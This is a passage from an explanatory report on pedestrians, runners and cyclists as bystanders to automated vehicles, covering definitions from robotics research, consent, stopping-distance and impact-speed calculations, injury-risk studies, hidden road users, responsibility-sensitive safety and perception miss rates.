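# Pedestrians, runners and cyclists as bystanders to automated vehicles: detection, speed and safety

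## Why call pedestrians, runners and cyclists bystanders to an automated vehicle?

Researchers who study how people and robots interact use the word "bystanders" for people who are near a robot but neither chose to use it nor control it. Suppose a car with nobody in the driver's seat is travelling at 30 miles per hour (48 km/h) down a residential street lined with parked cars. A woman is running on the pavement, a man is cycling ahead of the car in the same lane, and a pedestrian is waiting to cross at the corner. The passenger in the back ordered the trip by phone, but the other three had no part in it. They may not have noticed that the driver's seat is empty, and they have no button to press if the car does something wrong.

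An automated vehicle (AV) is a vehicle whose computer system does all the driving for at least part of a trip. The hardware and software that do this, from the sensors to the steering and braking commands, make up its automated driving system (ADS). SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2 the car steers and brakes, but a person must watch the road the whole time. At Level 4 the system needs no human driver but works only within set areas or conditions, such as one mapped part of a city. The car in the scene is a Level 4 vehicle. The company that runs it picks the streets it will drive on, with whatever permits local law requires, and the people who live on those streets mostly have no part in that choice.

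An automated vehicle goes through several steps before it brakes for a person on the street. Sensors (cameras, radar and, on many vehicles, lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses) record the street many times a second. Detection software uses their data to find and locate objects. Classification assigns each object a type, such as pedestrian or cyclist. Tracking links detections over time to estimate speed and heading. Prediction estimates where the person will be over the next few seconds, taking the type into account because cyclists and walkers move differently. Planning software then chooses the car's path and speed, and commands the brakes if the two paths may cross. Some developers train one neural network to do several of these steps together, but it still has to do the same work. All of this takes time, and at 30 miles per hour the car covers a little over 13 metres every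 second, which is why the stopping-distance formula starts with a delay.

An automated vehicle can determine that it needs to brake and still not do so. In 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2020), in *Autonomous vehicles and the ethical tension between occupant and non-occupant safety*, quote the investigators' preliminary finding that the system determined 1.3 seconds before impact that it needed emergency braking. Uber had disabled emergency braking while the car was under computer control, to avoid erratic driving. It relied on the operator in the car to step in, but had not designed the system to alert the operator.

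### Vulnerable road users

Road-safety agencies call runners and cyclists vulnerable road users, meaning road users without a protective vehicle body around them. The World Health Organization includes pedestrians, cyclists and riders of motorised two-wheelers in this group, and together they make up more than half of road deaths worldwide, according to Holländer, Colley and colleagues (2021) in *A Taxonomy of Vulnerable Road Users for HCI* (human-computer interaction). The European Commission's definition adds people with disabilities or reduced mobility and orientation.

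Research on AVs uses the term "vulnerable road users" much more loosely. Holländer and colleagues screened 251 publications from computing and traffic-research venues and kept 168. In 75 of those, the term meant only pedestrians, and another 42 dealt only with cyclists. A finding that a warning light helps "vulnerable road users" may therefore come from a study of pedestrians alone, which gives no reason to expect the same result for cyclists.

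Holländer and colleagues divide vulnerable road users into pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and users of what they call personal conveyances, such as wheelchairs, skateboards and pushchairs. People in any of these groups can also be labelled "especially vulnerable" if they are children, are about 60 or over, or have impaired vision, hearing, mobility or cognition. Pedestrians include anyone who moves on foot, so runners and walkers fall in the same group. This is probably good enough for designing signs and displays, which was their purpose. It is rather coarse for an ADS that has to predict where a person will be in two seconds, since a runner covers perhaps twice as much ground as a walker in that time. They order the groups by estimated top speed but draw no cut-offs, because speed is a spectrum.

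### Where the word "bystander" comes from

Being a bystander is about a person's relation to a machine, whereas vulnerability is about the person's body and what surrounds it. The idea of the bystander comes from robotics. Scholtz (2003), in *Theory and Evaluation of Human Robot Interactions*, asked what information people and robots need at different levels of interaction. Later that year, Scholtz and Bahrami (2003), in *Human-Robot Interaction*, listed five roles a person can have towards a robot. A supervisor oversees several robots and sends help when one needs it. An operator sets the robot's waypoints, drives it remotely or reprograms it on the spot. A mechanic deals with faulty sensors and hardware, and a teammate works with the robot on a shared task. A bystander has no formal training with the robot but must share its environment for a time, and so has to form some idea of how it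 will behave.

Scholtz and Bahrami give two examples of a bystander, one of them a traffic scene written years before driverless cars carried the public. A driver on a freeway notices that nobody is behind the wheel of the car in the next lane. Roadworks block the driver's own lane, and traffic is merging into one lane. The driver should be able to merge in front of the driverless car, and Scholtz and Bahrami ask how comfortable that would feel.

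So bystanders include people who are neither on foot nor vulnerable, such as a lorry driver in a steel cab next to an AV. The runner in the opening scene is both a bystander and a vulnerable road user, and she risks more than the lorry driver does by sharing the road with the AV.

The definition is the paper's lasting contribution, but the paper also reports an experiment, which did not involve roads. Scholtz and Bahrami were testing a way to measure how well an untrained person comes to understand a robot. They had 20 undergraduates each play for ten minutes with a Sony AIBO, a toy robot dog. They had programmed it in four ways: doglike or not doglike, and either consistent or partly random in its responses. Five students got each version. Before playing, the students guessed how one could interact with the dog, and only two named all three means (voice, buttons and a camera that responds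 to a pink ball). Afterwards they reported what the dog did in response to each of eleven inputs, and the researchers scored the answers. Groups of five are too small to support firm conclusions about how people understand robot dogs.

Later writers on robots in public have tended to use the word more narrowly. *The Forgotten in HRI* (2020), the outline of a workshop on human-robot interaction, proposed the name "incidentally copresent persons" for people who happen to be near a robot without seeking to interact with it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, likewise define bystanders as people with no prior intention to engage with the robot, and stress that they have no obligation to it either. In their field study, they staged a delivery robot getting stuck in public places and had it invite help through a pair of flip-open lenses. Most people walked past without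 paying it much attention, and adding a waving flagpole did not significantly increase engagement. For AVs, *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) similarly separates people who deal directly with a self-driving vehicle, such as passengers and backup drivers, from those affected by its presence on the road.

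In the narrow sense, a bystander is somebody whose presence or movement changes what the machine must do, without any exchange between the two. The merging driver of 2003 would not fit, because merging requires some exchange. The limits of the narrow sense depend on how interaction is defined.

### One runner, three cases

*Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) bases its definition of interaction on the space-sharing conflict, a situation from which an observer can reasonably infer that two or more road users intend to be in the same place at the same time in the near future. A road user's behaviour is interactive if it would have been different without that conflict, and an interaction takes place only when at least two road users behave interactively. In the paper's example, a pedestrian waits for a car to pass and the driver neither changes speed nor visibly looks,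 so there is no interaction. If instead the vehicle adapts and the pedestrian does not, the pedestrian is a bystander in the narrow sense.

While a runner is on the pavement, moving parallel to the road, nobody would infer that she and the car intend to use the same space, so there is at most a potential conflict and no interaction. Her presence should still affect the car's speed, because she may step off the kerb to get round a pram or a dustbin, and parked cars hide her from the sensors for moments at a time. A careful human driver slows a little or moves out for her even when she has done nothing to prompt it.

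Now she turns and runs across the road without looking. The conflict is obvious to anyone who can see both her and the car, but she is unaware of it. Markkula and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a driver sees an obvious conflict with a pedestrian who is absorbed in a mobile phone and hasn't noticed it. Only the vehicle can adapt, so this is not an interaction either. The outcome depends on how the car performs at each step from sensing to braking, and on how fast it was going when that process started.

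The definition depends on an observer's judgement, and from outside, a runner who has not seen the car may look just like one who has seen it and expects it to stop. Markkula and colleagues allow that a driver may stare straight ahead on purpose to show that he will not yield, and a runner can do the same. An ADS has no sure way of telling these cases apart. This does little harm if the car brakes in either case, but a great deal if the planning software assumes that the runner has seen the car and will stop.

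In the third case she stops at the kerb and waves the car on. In Markkula and colleagues' terms, the wave is mainly a request that the car move, and secondarily a signal about her own movement, roughly "I will go after you". It is explicit communication because it does not alter her own movement or perception. Stopping at the kerb is implicit communication because it changes her movement and also signals to the car. If the car had slowed for her and now speeds up, both have adapted, so this is an interaction and she is no longer a bystander in the narrow sense.

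But she cannot bring that about alone. If the ADS does not register her wave, and the car would have driven the same way without it, then only she has adapted and no interaction took place, even if she believes one did. She will have trouble telling whether the car responded to her. A human driver's head and eyes show where the driver is looking, but an AV's sensors typically do not turn towards what they register, so the car's movement is the only implicit sign it gives. An external display can add to that. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe a roof-mounted sign on Waymo's cars that shows people in front that the car is yielding to them and shows drivers behind why it has stopped. Such a sign lets the runner know what the car will do but does not let her influence it.

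All three cases may happen to the same person within ten seconds. In the narrow sense, she is a bystander only in the first two. In Scholtz and Bahrami's broader sense, she is a bystander throughout, because she shares the space without operating the car, supervising it, riding in it or having any training with it. The broader sense is more useful for safety, because she still has no control over the car and no training with it when she waves.

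### No training, no consent, no means of correction

Nobody trains the public to deal with AVs, so people rely on the expectations they already have. Students did this with the robot dog AIBO. Those whose AIBO talked and danced kept asking how to make it do doglike things, and several tried commands such as "sit" and "fetch". Those whose AIBO behaved partly at random were reluctant to call it random, and some blamed themselves for not working it out. An AV looks like a car, so people will presumably expect it to behave like a car with a driver. Markkula and colleagues reviewed the studies up to 2020 and thought that pedestrians interpret highly automated vehicles in a way not vastly different from ordinary ones. That helps as long as the AV behaves like an ordinary vehicle.

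When a machine does not behave as people expect, an untrained person finds out late. Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024), in *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, filmed a pedestrian who was walking behind a delivery robot, adjusted their pace to it, and almost fell over it when it stopped abruptly at some floor markings. There was no visible obstacle.

Bystanders have not given informed consent either. Borenstein and colleagues write that a large-scale experiment is under way on public roads without anything close to informed consent from the citizens of the cities concerned, including what they call non-occupants, the people outside the vehicle. The case for an individual right to refuse is weak, because nobody asks pedestrians to consent to human drivers, some of them drunk, and no city could collect a signature from everyone who walks past. But Borenstein and colleagues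 also complain that the public did not have enough say before a technology with large effects on daily life arrived, and the difficulty of getting individual consent does not answer that complaint. They mention a feasible substitute, in which lawmakers would require developers to demonstrate that AVs make people outside the vehicle safer than ordinary driving does. In 2020 they knew of no proposed legislation that specified what such a demonstration would consist of or who would judge it.

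Bystanders' lack of consent matters more because they are not the manufacturer's customers. Borenstein and colleagues quote a Mercedes-Benz manager who said in 2016 that if a car can be sure of saving one life, it should save the one inside. They also point out that a manufacturer has much better data about its passengers than about strangers on the pavement, and could keep improving passenger safety for years while neglecting everyone else's.

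Bystanders also have less power to correct a mistake than people in the other roles on the 2003 list. The supervisor can send an operator, the operator can take over, the mechanic can read the logs, and the teammate can speak or gesture and expect some confirmation that the robot understood. The bystander can only get out of the way, if there is time, and complain afterwards.

When the runner does nothing to help, her safety depends on two things that the vehicle's operator controls: whether the system detects her in time, and how fast the car is moving when it does. Kerbs, crossings and street lighting matter too, but the operator does not build them. Her own caution lowers her risk, but the operator cannot rely on it, least of all from the groups that Holländer and colleagues call especially vulnerable. A child may not look, and a person with impaired hearing may not notice an electric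 car behind them.

Some developers have still wanted to rely on bystanders' cooperation. Borenstein and colleagues cite the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng, who summed up the advice to pedestrians as "Please be lawful and please be considerate". The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that the promise had been to eliminate traffic deaths, but that this now seemed to require all humans to change their behaviour. A technical version of the same idea is for cyclists to carry beacons that AVs can detect. Borenstein and colleagues see some merit in it, for instance where a camera system detects certain skin tones less well than others, but their doubts seem weightier to me.

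Cyclists forget their beacons, batteries run out, and designers may come to rely on a signal that only some people carry. A beacon can also give cyclists false security, because being detected does not protect them if the car is going too fast to stop in time.

### Traffic participants with rights of their own

Many people who study streets dislike the word "bystander", and they have a case. A pedestrian on a marked crossing has priority over cars in many places, and a cyclist in the lane is traffic just as a van is, so neither is merely looking on. The word can also suggest that the road belongs to vehicles and that people on foot are intruding. *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a field study at a crosswalk, instead treats pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers as external road users who interact with the AV.

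Pelikan and colleagues support the same complaint with about twelve hours of video. They followed Starship delivery robots, which are knee-high and weigh about 35 kilograms, through Milton Keynes and Northampton. People rarely paid the robots open attention but kept making room for them. A window cleaner stopped work to let one through. A restaurant worker pulled back a trolley and waited for the robot to pass before placing a traffic cone. Two people walking abreast fell into single file and squeezed past a lamp-post. Pelikan and colleagues conclude that such people are "members of the street" with projects of their own, who are incidental only from the designer's point of view, and they caution against treating words like *bystander* as fixed categories. They add that accommodating a robot does not mean accepting it.

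A pedestrian with right of way is still a bystander. Right of way settles who ought to yield, but it gives her no training and no control over the car, and it does not stop a car that has failed to detect her. If anything, the vehicle has to do more, because she is entitled to have it adapt to her. Pelikan and colleagues filmed the unnoticed work people do to make room for a 35-kilogram robot moving at walking pace. Someone who doesn't make room for that robot risks a bruised shin, far less than they would risk with a car. An operator who wants to show that its cars are safe therefore cannot count pedestrians' dodging as a safety measure.

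The bystander idea is not enough on its own, because an ADS that treated everyone near the kerb as an unpredictable object would drive very slowly or stop at every corner. Markkula and colleagues warn that overcautious AVs may cause congestion and frustration, and that AVs that behave unexpectedly may cause crashes. An ADS has to interpret and respond to the people around it, and in that respect they are full participants. The bystander idea sets a minimum standard that keeps people safe when the ADS misreads them or they change their minds. An ADS may reasonably treat the runner's wave as a reason to move off, provided the car is still going slowly enough to stop if she changes her mind or was waving to a friend across the road.

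## How do speed and detection distance decide whether a person is hit?

Whether a car stops in time for the runner depends on how fast it is going, how far ahead she is when the ADS detects her, how long the ADS takes to apply the brakes, and how hard the car brakes. The formulas below relate these four quantities. They leave out steering because a car between parked vehicles and oncoming traffic often has no room to steer.

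During the delay *t* the car holds its speed *v* and covers v·t metres. Then it brakes at a steady deceleration *a*. Each metre of braking takes 2a off the square of the speed, so the car needs v²/(2a) metres to come to rest. The stopping distance is the sum:

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

Now put a person *s* metres ahead at the moment of detection. If v·t is more than s, the car reaches her before the brakes act and hits her at full speed. Otherwise it has s − v·t metres left for braking, and it hits her at

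√(v² − 2a(s − v·t))

If the quantity under the root is zero or negative, the car stops in time. Setting d equal to s and solving for v gives the highest speed that still allows a stop:

a(−t + √(t² + 2s/a))

Consider a person standing in a car's path 10 metres ahead, where the car starts braking after 0.5 seconds and slows at 7 m/s² (hard braking on a dry road). The car can stop in time only if it is going no faster than 8.8 m/s, or just under 20 mph (32 km/h). At 25 mph, it travels 5.6 metres before it starts to brake and hits the person at about 18 mph. At exactly 20 mph, it needs 10.2 metres to stop, so it hits the person at about 3.5 mph.

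So approaching 5 mph faster raises the impact speed by about 14 mph. The faster car starts braking closer to her, and it also loses less speed per metre, because each metre of braking reduces the square of the speed by the same amount. After 4.4 metres of full braking, the 25 mph car has slowed by only about 7 mph. It hits her before it reaches the last few metres of its stopping distance, where a braking car loses most of its speed.

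### A longer delay, a wet road, a shorter view

Half a second is a fairly optimistic delay. In *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023) put the time a perception system needs to classify and track a new road user at 0.4 seconds or less, but they assume a full second before the car responds because the brakes also take time to act. A deceleration of 5 m/s² is reasonable for a wet road. The table gives the impact speed for a person 10 metres ahead.

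| Approach speed | 0.5 s delay, dry | 1 s delay, dry | 0.5 s delay, wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | stops | stops | stops |
| 20 mph | 3.5 mph | 18 mph | 11 mph |
| 25 mph | 18 mph | 25 mph | 20 mph |
| 30 mph | 26 mph | 30 mph | 27 mph |
| Highest safe speed | 20 mph | 15 mph | 17 mph |

At this short distance, the extra half-second of delay matters more than the wet road. With a one-second delay, the car travelling at 25 mph covers 11 metres before it brakes. Ice reduces braking much more than water does. Graubohm and colleagues note that deceleration in winter can fall below 1 m/s², and at 1 m/s² the highest safe speed in the example is 9 mph, even with the short delay.

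Doubling the distance at which the ADS detects a person less than doubles the highest safe speed, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. If the ADS detects the person at 20 metres instead of 10, the highest safe speed rises from 20 mph to 30 mph.

*A Configurable Simulation Framework for Safety Assessment of Vulnerable Road Users* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulates a car travelling at 15 m/s (34 mph) towards a pedestrian crossing at 1.8 m/s. The car's sensor had a range of 20 metres. Its planning software was meant to slow gently for anyone more than two seconds away and brake hard for anyone nearer. At 15 m/s, two seconds is 30 metres, so the car could not detect anyone early enough to slow gently, and it hit the pedestrian. When a roadside unit also reported the pedestrian's position by radio, the car began to slow about a second earlier and the pedestrian got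 across. The simulation assumed a perfectly reliable radio link with no delay, so it shows that slowing a second earlier can prevent a collision, but not that a real link would make this possible.

### How badly the impact injures

Trauma researchers grade injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, from 1 (minor) to 6, and classify a victim by their worst injury. A score of 3 or more counts as serious. According to the Road Safety Foundation's *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025), most studies define the highest safe speed as the one at which the risk of serious or fatal injury is 10%, though some deaths will still occur below that speed.

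The broadest evidence on deaths comes from *The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality* (Hussain, Feng and colleagues, 2019), which pooled 20 studies from six countries. Fifteen of them covered deaths among 36,138 pedestrians struck by the fronts of motor vehicles. Each extra km/h of impact speed raised the odds of death by 11% (95% confidence interval 10% to 12%), so an extra 10 km/h nearly tripled them. The risk of death was 5% at 30 km/h (19 mph), 10% at 37 km/h (23 mph) and 50% at 59 km/h (37 mph).

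These risk estimates are probably too high. Crash databases are more likely to include severe crashes than mild ones, and only five of the 20 studies weighted their data to correct for this. Hussain and colleagues also found signs of publication bias and a change in results over time, largely due to a few early studies.

Monfort and Mueller (2025), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, did apply such weights. They work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, and analysed 202 crashes from Michigan, California, New Jersey and Texas in which the front of a car, SUV or pickup struck a pedestrian aged 16 to 92. Each extra km/h raised the odds of death by 13% (9% to 20%) and of serious or fatal injury by 10% (7% to 13%). The risk of death reached 10% at 50 km/h (31 mph), a much higher speed than in the pooled estimate, but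 the risk of serious injury reached 10% at 24 km/h (15 mph). The two studies found similar increases in risk with speed but different risks at a given speed. Monfort and Mueller's estimate for deaths is also much less precise than the pooled one because it is based on only 202 crashes.

Their published formula converts the impact speeds in the worked example into risks of serious injury for a pedestrian of average age (42) hit by a vehicle of average front height. The risk is about 2% when the car approaches at 20 mph and hits at 3.5 mph, though that impact speed is at the very edge of the data. It is about 15% when the car approaches at 25 mph and about 36% at 30 mph. Lengthening the delay to one second raises the risk for the 25 mph approach from about 15% to about 33%.

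Age makes a large difference to the risk at a given impact speed. In Monfort and Mueller's formula, being 70 instead of 30 adds as much risk of serious injury as an extra 13 km/h (8 mph) of impact speed. Earlier US figures that the City of New York (2025) posted on its rules website are similar, with a 70-year-old struck at 25 mph facing about the same risk as a 30-year-old struck at 35 mph.

The height of the vehicle's front also affects the risk of injury, mainly at higher speeds. Monfort and Mueller measured the height at which the front of each vehicle turns into the bonnet. At 24 km/h (15 mph), the risk of serious injury was 9% for the median-height car and 11% for the median-height pickup, which was 33 cm taller. At 56 km/h (35 mph), it was 52% for the car and 91% for the pickup. A tall front strikes the torso instead of the legs and tends to throw the victim forward into the road,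 where the vehicle may run over them.

Monfort and Mueller left out everyone under 16 because the effect of front height depends on the victim's own height. Robinson, Edwards and colleagues (2025) fill part of that gap with a meta-analysis of 24 studies, *Do sports utility vehicles and light truck vehicles cause more severe injuries*. Compared with an ordinary car, an SUV, pickup or small van raised the odds that a struck pedestrian or cyclist died by 44% in samples of adults or all ages (33% to 56%) and by 82% among children (57% to 111%). Most of the comparisons came from the United States and did not adjust for differences between the crashes, such as location, but the estimates were similar for pedestrians and cyclists, and front height provides a clear mechanism. The findings are relevant to automated vehicles because operators choose the shape of their vehicles as well as their speed.

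For cyclists, the relevant speed is the closing speed between bicycle and car. Lübbe, Wu and Jeppsson (2022), in *Safe speeds*, found in German crash data that the risk of serious injury reached 10% at a closing speed of 44 km/h for cyclists and 29 km/h for pedestrians. If an oncoming cyclist is riding at 20 km/h, the closing speed reaches 44 km/h when the car is travelling at only 24 km/h (15 mph). Lübbe and colleagues accordingly put the safe speed limit for cars at 20 to 25 km/h among cyclists and 25 km/h among pedestrians.

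### A person who is moving

So far the person has stood still in the car's path. Suppose instead that she is hidden behind a parked van, 2 metres to the side of the path, and comes out at a steady pace. She reaches the path in about 1.4 seconds if she walks at 1.4 m/s, or about 0.6 seconds if she runs at 3.5 m/s, an easy pace for a regular runner.

If the car is very close when a person appears, its front passes before she reaches its path. If it is further away than its stopping distance, it can stop. At distances in between, it may be able to do neither. A 20 mph car can stop from 10.2 metres or more, and it passes ahead of the walker if it is within 12.8 metres when she appears, so it can always do one or the other. It passes ahead of the runner only from within 5.1 metres. If she appears when the car is between 5.1 and 10.2 metres away, it will probably hit her, unless she has already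 run clear.

The stretch disappears when the car covers at least its own stopping distance in the time *T* that the person needs to reach its path. With the stopping-distance formula, that condition becomes

v ≤ 2a(T − t)

In the worked example, the car's speed limit is 13 m/s (29 mph) for the walker and 1 m/s (about 2 mph) for the runner. After its delay, the car has 0.93 seconds left to brake for the walker and 0.07 seconds for the runner, which is too short for it to slow much. The formula leaves out the chance that the runner hits the side of the car, which no choice of speed can rule out. It also assumes that she is already at full pace when she appears. Someone who starts from a standstill takes longer to reach the car's path, which gives the car more time to brake.

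A cyclist who comes out of a driveway from behind a hedge at 5 m/s (11 mph) covers the 2 metres in 0.4 seconds, before the car has begun to brake. The formula then gives a negative number, which means that no speed guarantees the car will either stop in time or get past.

A car can avoid a cyclist riding ahead in the same lane much more easily than someone standing still. At 25 mph, a car behind a rider doing 5 m/s closes the gap at only 6.2 m/s. It needs a gap of 5.8 metres to slow to the rider's speed, compared with 14.5 metres to stop for someone standing still. But if the rider falls, the car needs most of the 14.5 metres, so an ADS that follows at 5.8 metres is relying on the rider to stay upright.

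### When a parked vehicle blocks the view

A person is occluded when something hides them from the sensors. Cameras and lidar need a clear line of sight, so a lidar that reaches 300 metres detects no more behind a van than one that reaches 50. The distance at which the person comes into view depends on where the van is and where she steps out from behind it, as a child did in front of a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026.

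Better sensors and faster computers can still shorten the delay, but with no delay at all, the limit is 8 m/s (18 mph) for the runner 2 metres to the side and 5.6 m/s (13 mph) for the cyclist. Even with a perfect detector, a car doing 30 mph would hit each of them in some positions.

Sensor placement helps a vehicle see past obstructions. Graubohm and colleagues note that a roof-mounted sensor can see over the low bonnet of a small parked car, and that a sensor at the front corner begins to see round a large vehicle sooner than one behind the windscreen. Neither can see through a motorhome, but a roadside sensor like the one He and colleagues simulated could cover the hidden space where a city has installed one.

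The car can also move over. If the runner starts 3 metres from the car's path instead of 2, the limit rises from 1 m/s to 5 m/s (11 mph). Graubohm and colleagues cite earlier work that treats sideways distance as the most important measure against what the sensors cannot detect. On a narrow street with oncoming traffic, though, the car has no room to move over, so the ADS can change only the car's speed.

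### Responsibility-sensitive safety

Responsibility-sensitive safety, or RSS, is the best-known attempt to write such limits down as rules. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli driving-technology company, set it out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted a mathematical version of the legal duty to drive with reasonable care, one that a computer could follow and an engineer could check. They start from five common-sense rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not take the right of way when others have not given it, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident whenever you can do so without causing another.

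The central formula gives the safe gap to a vehicle ahead, assuming that vehicle brakes as hard as it reasonably might while the car behind accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes no harder than a reasonable minimum. If whatever is ahead is standing still and the car behind does not accelerate, the formula reduces to d = v·t + v²/(2a), where d is the gap, v is the car's speed, t is its response time and a is its minimum braking rate. The paper proves that if every car keeps this gap and brakes when it becomes too short, no car will run into the one in front.

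The proof holds only if its assumptions do, so it fails if a car in front brakes harder than the assumed maximum. Assuming unlimited braking would mean treating every moving car as if it were parked, and traffic would stop flowing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore argue that regulators should set the assumed values, with different ones for robots and humans and for wet or icy roads.

Pedestrians are harder because they can change direction at once and their route is often unclear. In *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* (2018), quoted by Graubohm and colleagues, Mobileye found that a car must drive slower than 1 m/s past parked cars, even at a sideways distance of 5 metres, if it assumes that a hidden pedestrian may run as fast as a human can. Mobileye called this "too defensive". The formula for moving people gives a similar answer, since a sprinter at 10 m/s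 covers 5 metres in the half-second before the brakes act.

Under the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model, a car is not responsible for hitting a previously hidden pedestrian if it does not accelerate after the pedestrian comes into view and its average speed from then until the collision is lower than the pedestrian's.

Graubohm and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with the complaint about defensive driving, because at ordinary walking speeds the second condition may hold the car below 10 km/h (6 mph) near parked vehicles. Under the same condition, a car that hits a walker escapes responsibility only if it averaged less than 1.4 m/s after she appeared, but a car that hits a sprinter may have averaged up to 10 m/s (22 mph). The rule therefore lets the car go faster when the person moves faster, although the car would need to go slower to avoid hitting them. That makes some sense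 as a way of assigning blame, which Graubohm and colleagues say is the main purpose of RSS. But a car that is not to blame can still injure a child, and a rule meant to protect bystanders has to limit how often that happens.

### The speed assumed for a hidden person

Another approach is to plan as if someone were already standing at the edge of the area the sensors cover. In an early simulation study, *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (2018), a car without such a rule sped back up at a crossing that another vehicle partly hid, and narrowly missed the pedestrian behind that vehicle.

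*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) describes a planner that keeps two plans. One assumes that the road is clear beyond the edge of view. The other is an emergency stop, which the car must be able to begin one planning cycle (0.2 seconds) later. In a simulation with a stationary vehicle hidden behind the crest of a hill, a version that checked only visible obstacles could not stop in time, while the two-plan version slowed before the crest. A stationary obstacle is easier to plan for than a moving one because the planner does not have to assume a speed for it.

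Graubohm and colleagues apply the highest-safe-speed formula to hidden people. Their simulated car passes 1 metre to the side of a parked motorhome on a road with a 50 km/h limit. They assume that the hidden person walks at 1.6 m/s, a figure from an industrial safety standard, and that the car takes 1 second to respond and brakes at 6.5 m/s². The car has to start slowing about 20 metres before the motorhome, and its highest safe speed briefly falls below 1 m/s. On a narrower street with three motorhomes and a 30 km/h limit, the trip took 29.1 seconds instead of 16.8. When they assumed a sprinting pedestrian, a slow response and black ice, it took 76 seconds.

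Graubohm and colleagues do not recommend driving this way. They describe the braking as extremely uncomfortable and point out that even the moderate version would not save a child who is running or riding a bicycle. If road users will not accept such slow traffic, they say, the remaining options are to remove the hiding places beside the lane or to agree publicly that some of these collisions will happen.

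Whether a car hits an undetected person depends heavily on how fast its planner assumes that person could be moving. In *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023), a planner assumes that a pedestrian hidden between two parked cars moves at no more than 0.84 m/s, which is slower than most adults walk. The simulated pedestrian then walks out at exactly 0.84 m/s, and the car stops. The test shows that the planner works when its assumption is true, but not whether the car would stop for a faster pedestrian.

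More recent work uses higher pedestrian speeds. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) produces training examples for neural networks that drive, using a hand-written program that slows the vehicle before every blocked view. Its simulated pedestrians, a fifth of them children, emerge at 1.27 to 2.80 m/s. *OnCue* (2026), which generates test scenes with hidden road users, bases its maximum pedestrian speeds on measurements of sprinters and includes cyclists who pull out.

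The table applies the formula for moving people to several assumed speeds, with the person 2 metres to the side, a 0.5-second delay and braking at 7 m/s².

| Assumed speed of the hidden person | Time to reach the car's path | Highest safe speed of the car |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 m/s (*Overcoming the Fear of the Dark*) | 2.4 s | 59 mph |
| 1.4 m/s (ordinary walk) | 1.4 s | 29 mph |
| 1.6 m/s (Graubohm and colleagues) | 1.25 s | 23 mph |
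| 2.8 m/s (top speed in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel*) | 0.7 s | 7 mph |
| 3.5 m/s (runner) | 0.6 s | 2 mph |
| 5 m/s (cyclist) | 0.4 s | none |

Assuming that a pedestrian moves at 0.84 m/s places no limit on a car's speed in a city street, while assuming 2.8 m/s limits the car to a jogging pace. The standard tests of automatic emergency braking are near the lenient end. In the European consumer test, the child dummy that comes out from behind a parked vehicle moves at 5 km/h (1.4 m/s), but Graubohm and colleagues note that even young children can run twice as fast. A car that passes this test at 25 mph may therefore be unable to avoid hitting a running child.

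No single assumed speed is right for everyone who enters the road. A planner that allows for every sprinter would barely move the car, while one that allows only for slow walkers ignores many of the people who run into the road. Standards bodies have begun to specify which assumptions a developer must state, but Graubohm and colleagues argue that the choice of values needs a public decision. To quantify the remaining risk, a developer would also have to know how often and how fast people step out from hidden places on the streets where its cars drive.

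## What must the perception system do, and whom does it miss?

The stopping-distance formula starts when the ADS registers the person ahead. The perception system, the part of the ADS that turns sensor data into a list of objects with positions, types and speeds, determines when that happens. Its detection distance is how far ahead a person is when the system first registers them reliably enough for the car to act. To stop in time, the car needs a detection distance at least as long as its stopping distance, which on a dry road with a half-second delay is 10 metres at 20 mph, 20 metres at 30 mph and 32 metres at 40 mph. On a wet road with a one-second delay, the distances are 17, 31 and 50 metres.

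Modern sensors reach much further than that. In a city, the hard part is to detect every person within those distances quickly and not lose track of them.

The planner also needs the person's speed and direction, because a runner reaches the car's path much sooner than a walker. A single camera image does not show how fast a person is moving, so the system has to compare positions over time. *A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* (Turkcan, 2026) describes a camera on a pole that warns pedestrians and cyclists about each other. Its software compares positions four frames apart, at 30 frames a second, so it can first estimate a person's speed 0.13 seconds after detecting them. If the two positions are each 5 centimetres out in opposite directions, that estimate is wrong by 0.75 m/s, about half of walking pace. Measuring over half a second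 would reduce the error to 0.2 m/s, but a car at 30 mph covers 6.7 metres in that time.

People also disappear briefly behind a lamp-post, a passing van or one another. Tracking software should keep the same track for each person through the gap, because a new track has no speed history. For *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed volunteers in a Montreal car park and ran three tracking programs on the output of five detectors. The longer test video had 35 true tracks, but the best-scoring combination of detector and tracking program produced 451, and some others produced more than 1,000.

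Turkcan's software keeps tracking a person it can no longer detect for up to ten seconds by assuming that they continue at the same velocity. This assumption is reasonable for one second, but after ten, a walker could be 14 metres further on or still standing behind a van. A planner should therefore expand the area where the person might be as time passes.

### One missed frame and one missed second

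The miss rate is the share of people present whom the perception system fails to detect. The danger of a given miss rate depends on how long each miss lasts.

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 mph and its software processes ten camera frames a second. A woman is standing in its path 16 metres ahead, and the car needs 14.5 metres to stop. If the detector misses her in one frame and finds her in the next, the car travels 1.1 metres in between. It then has 14.9 metres left and stops about 40 centimetres short of her.

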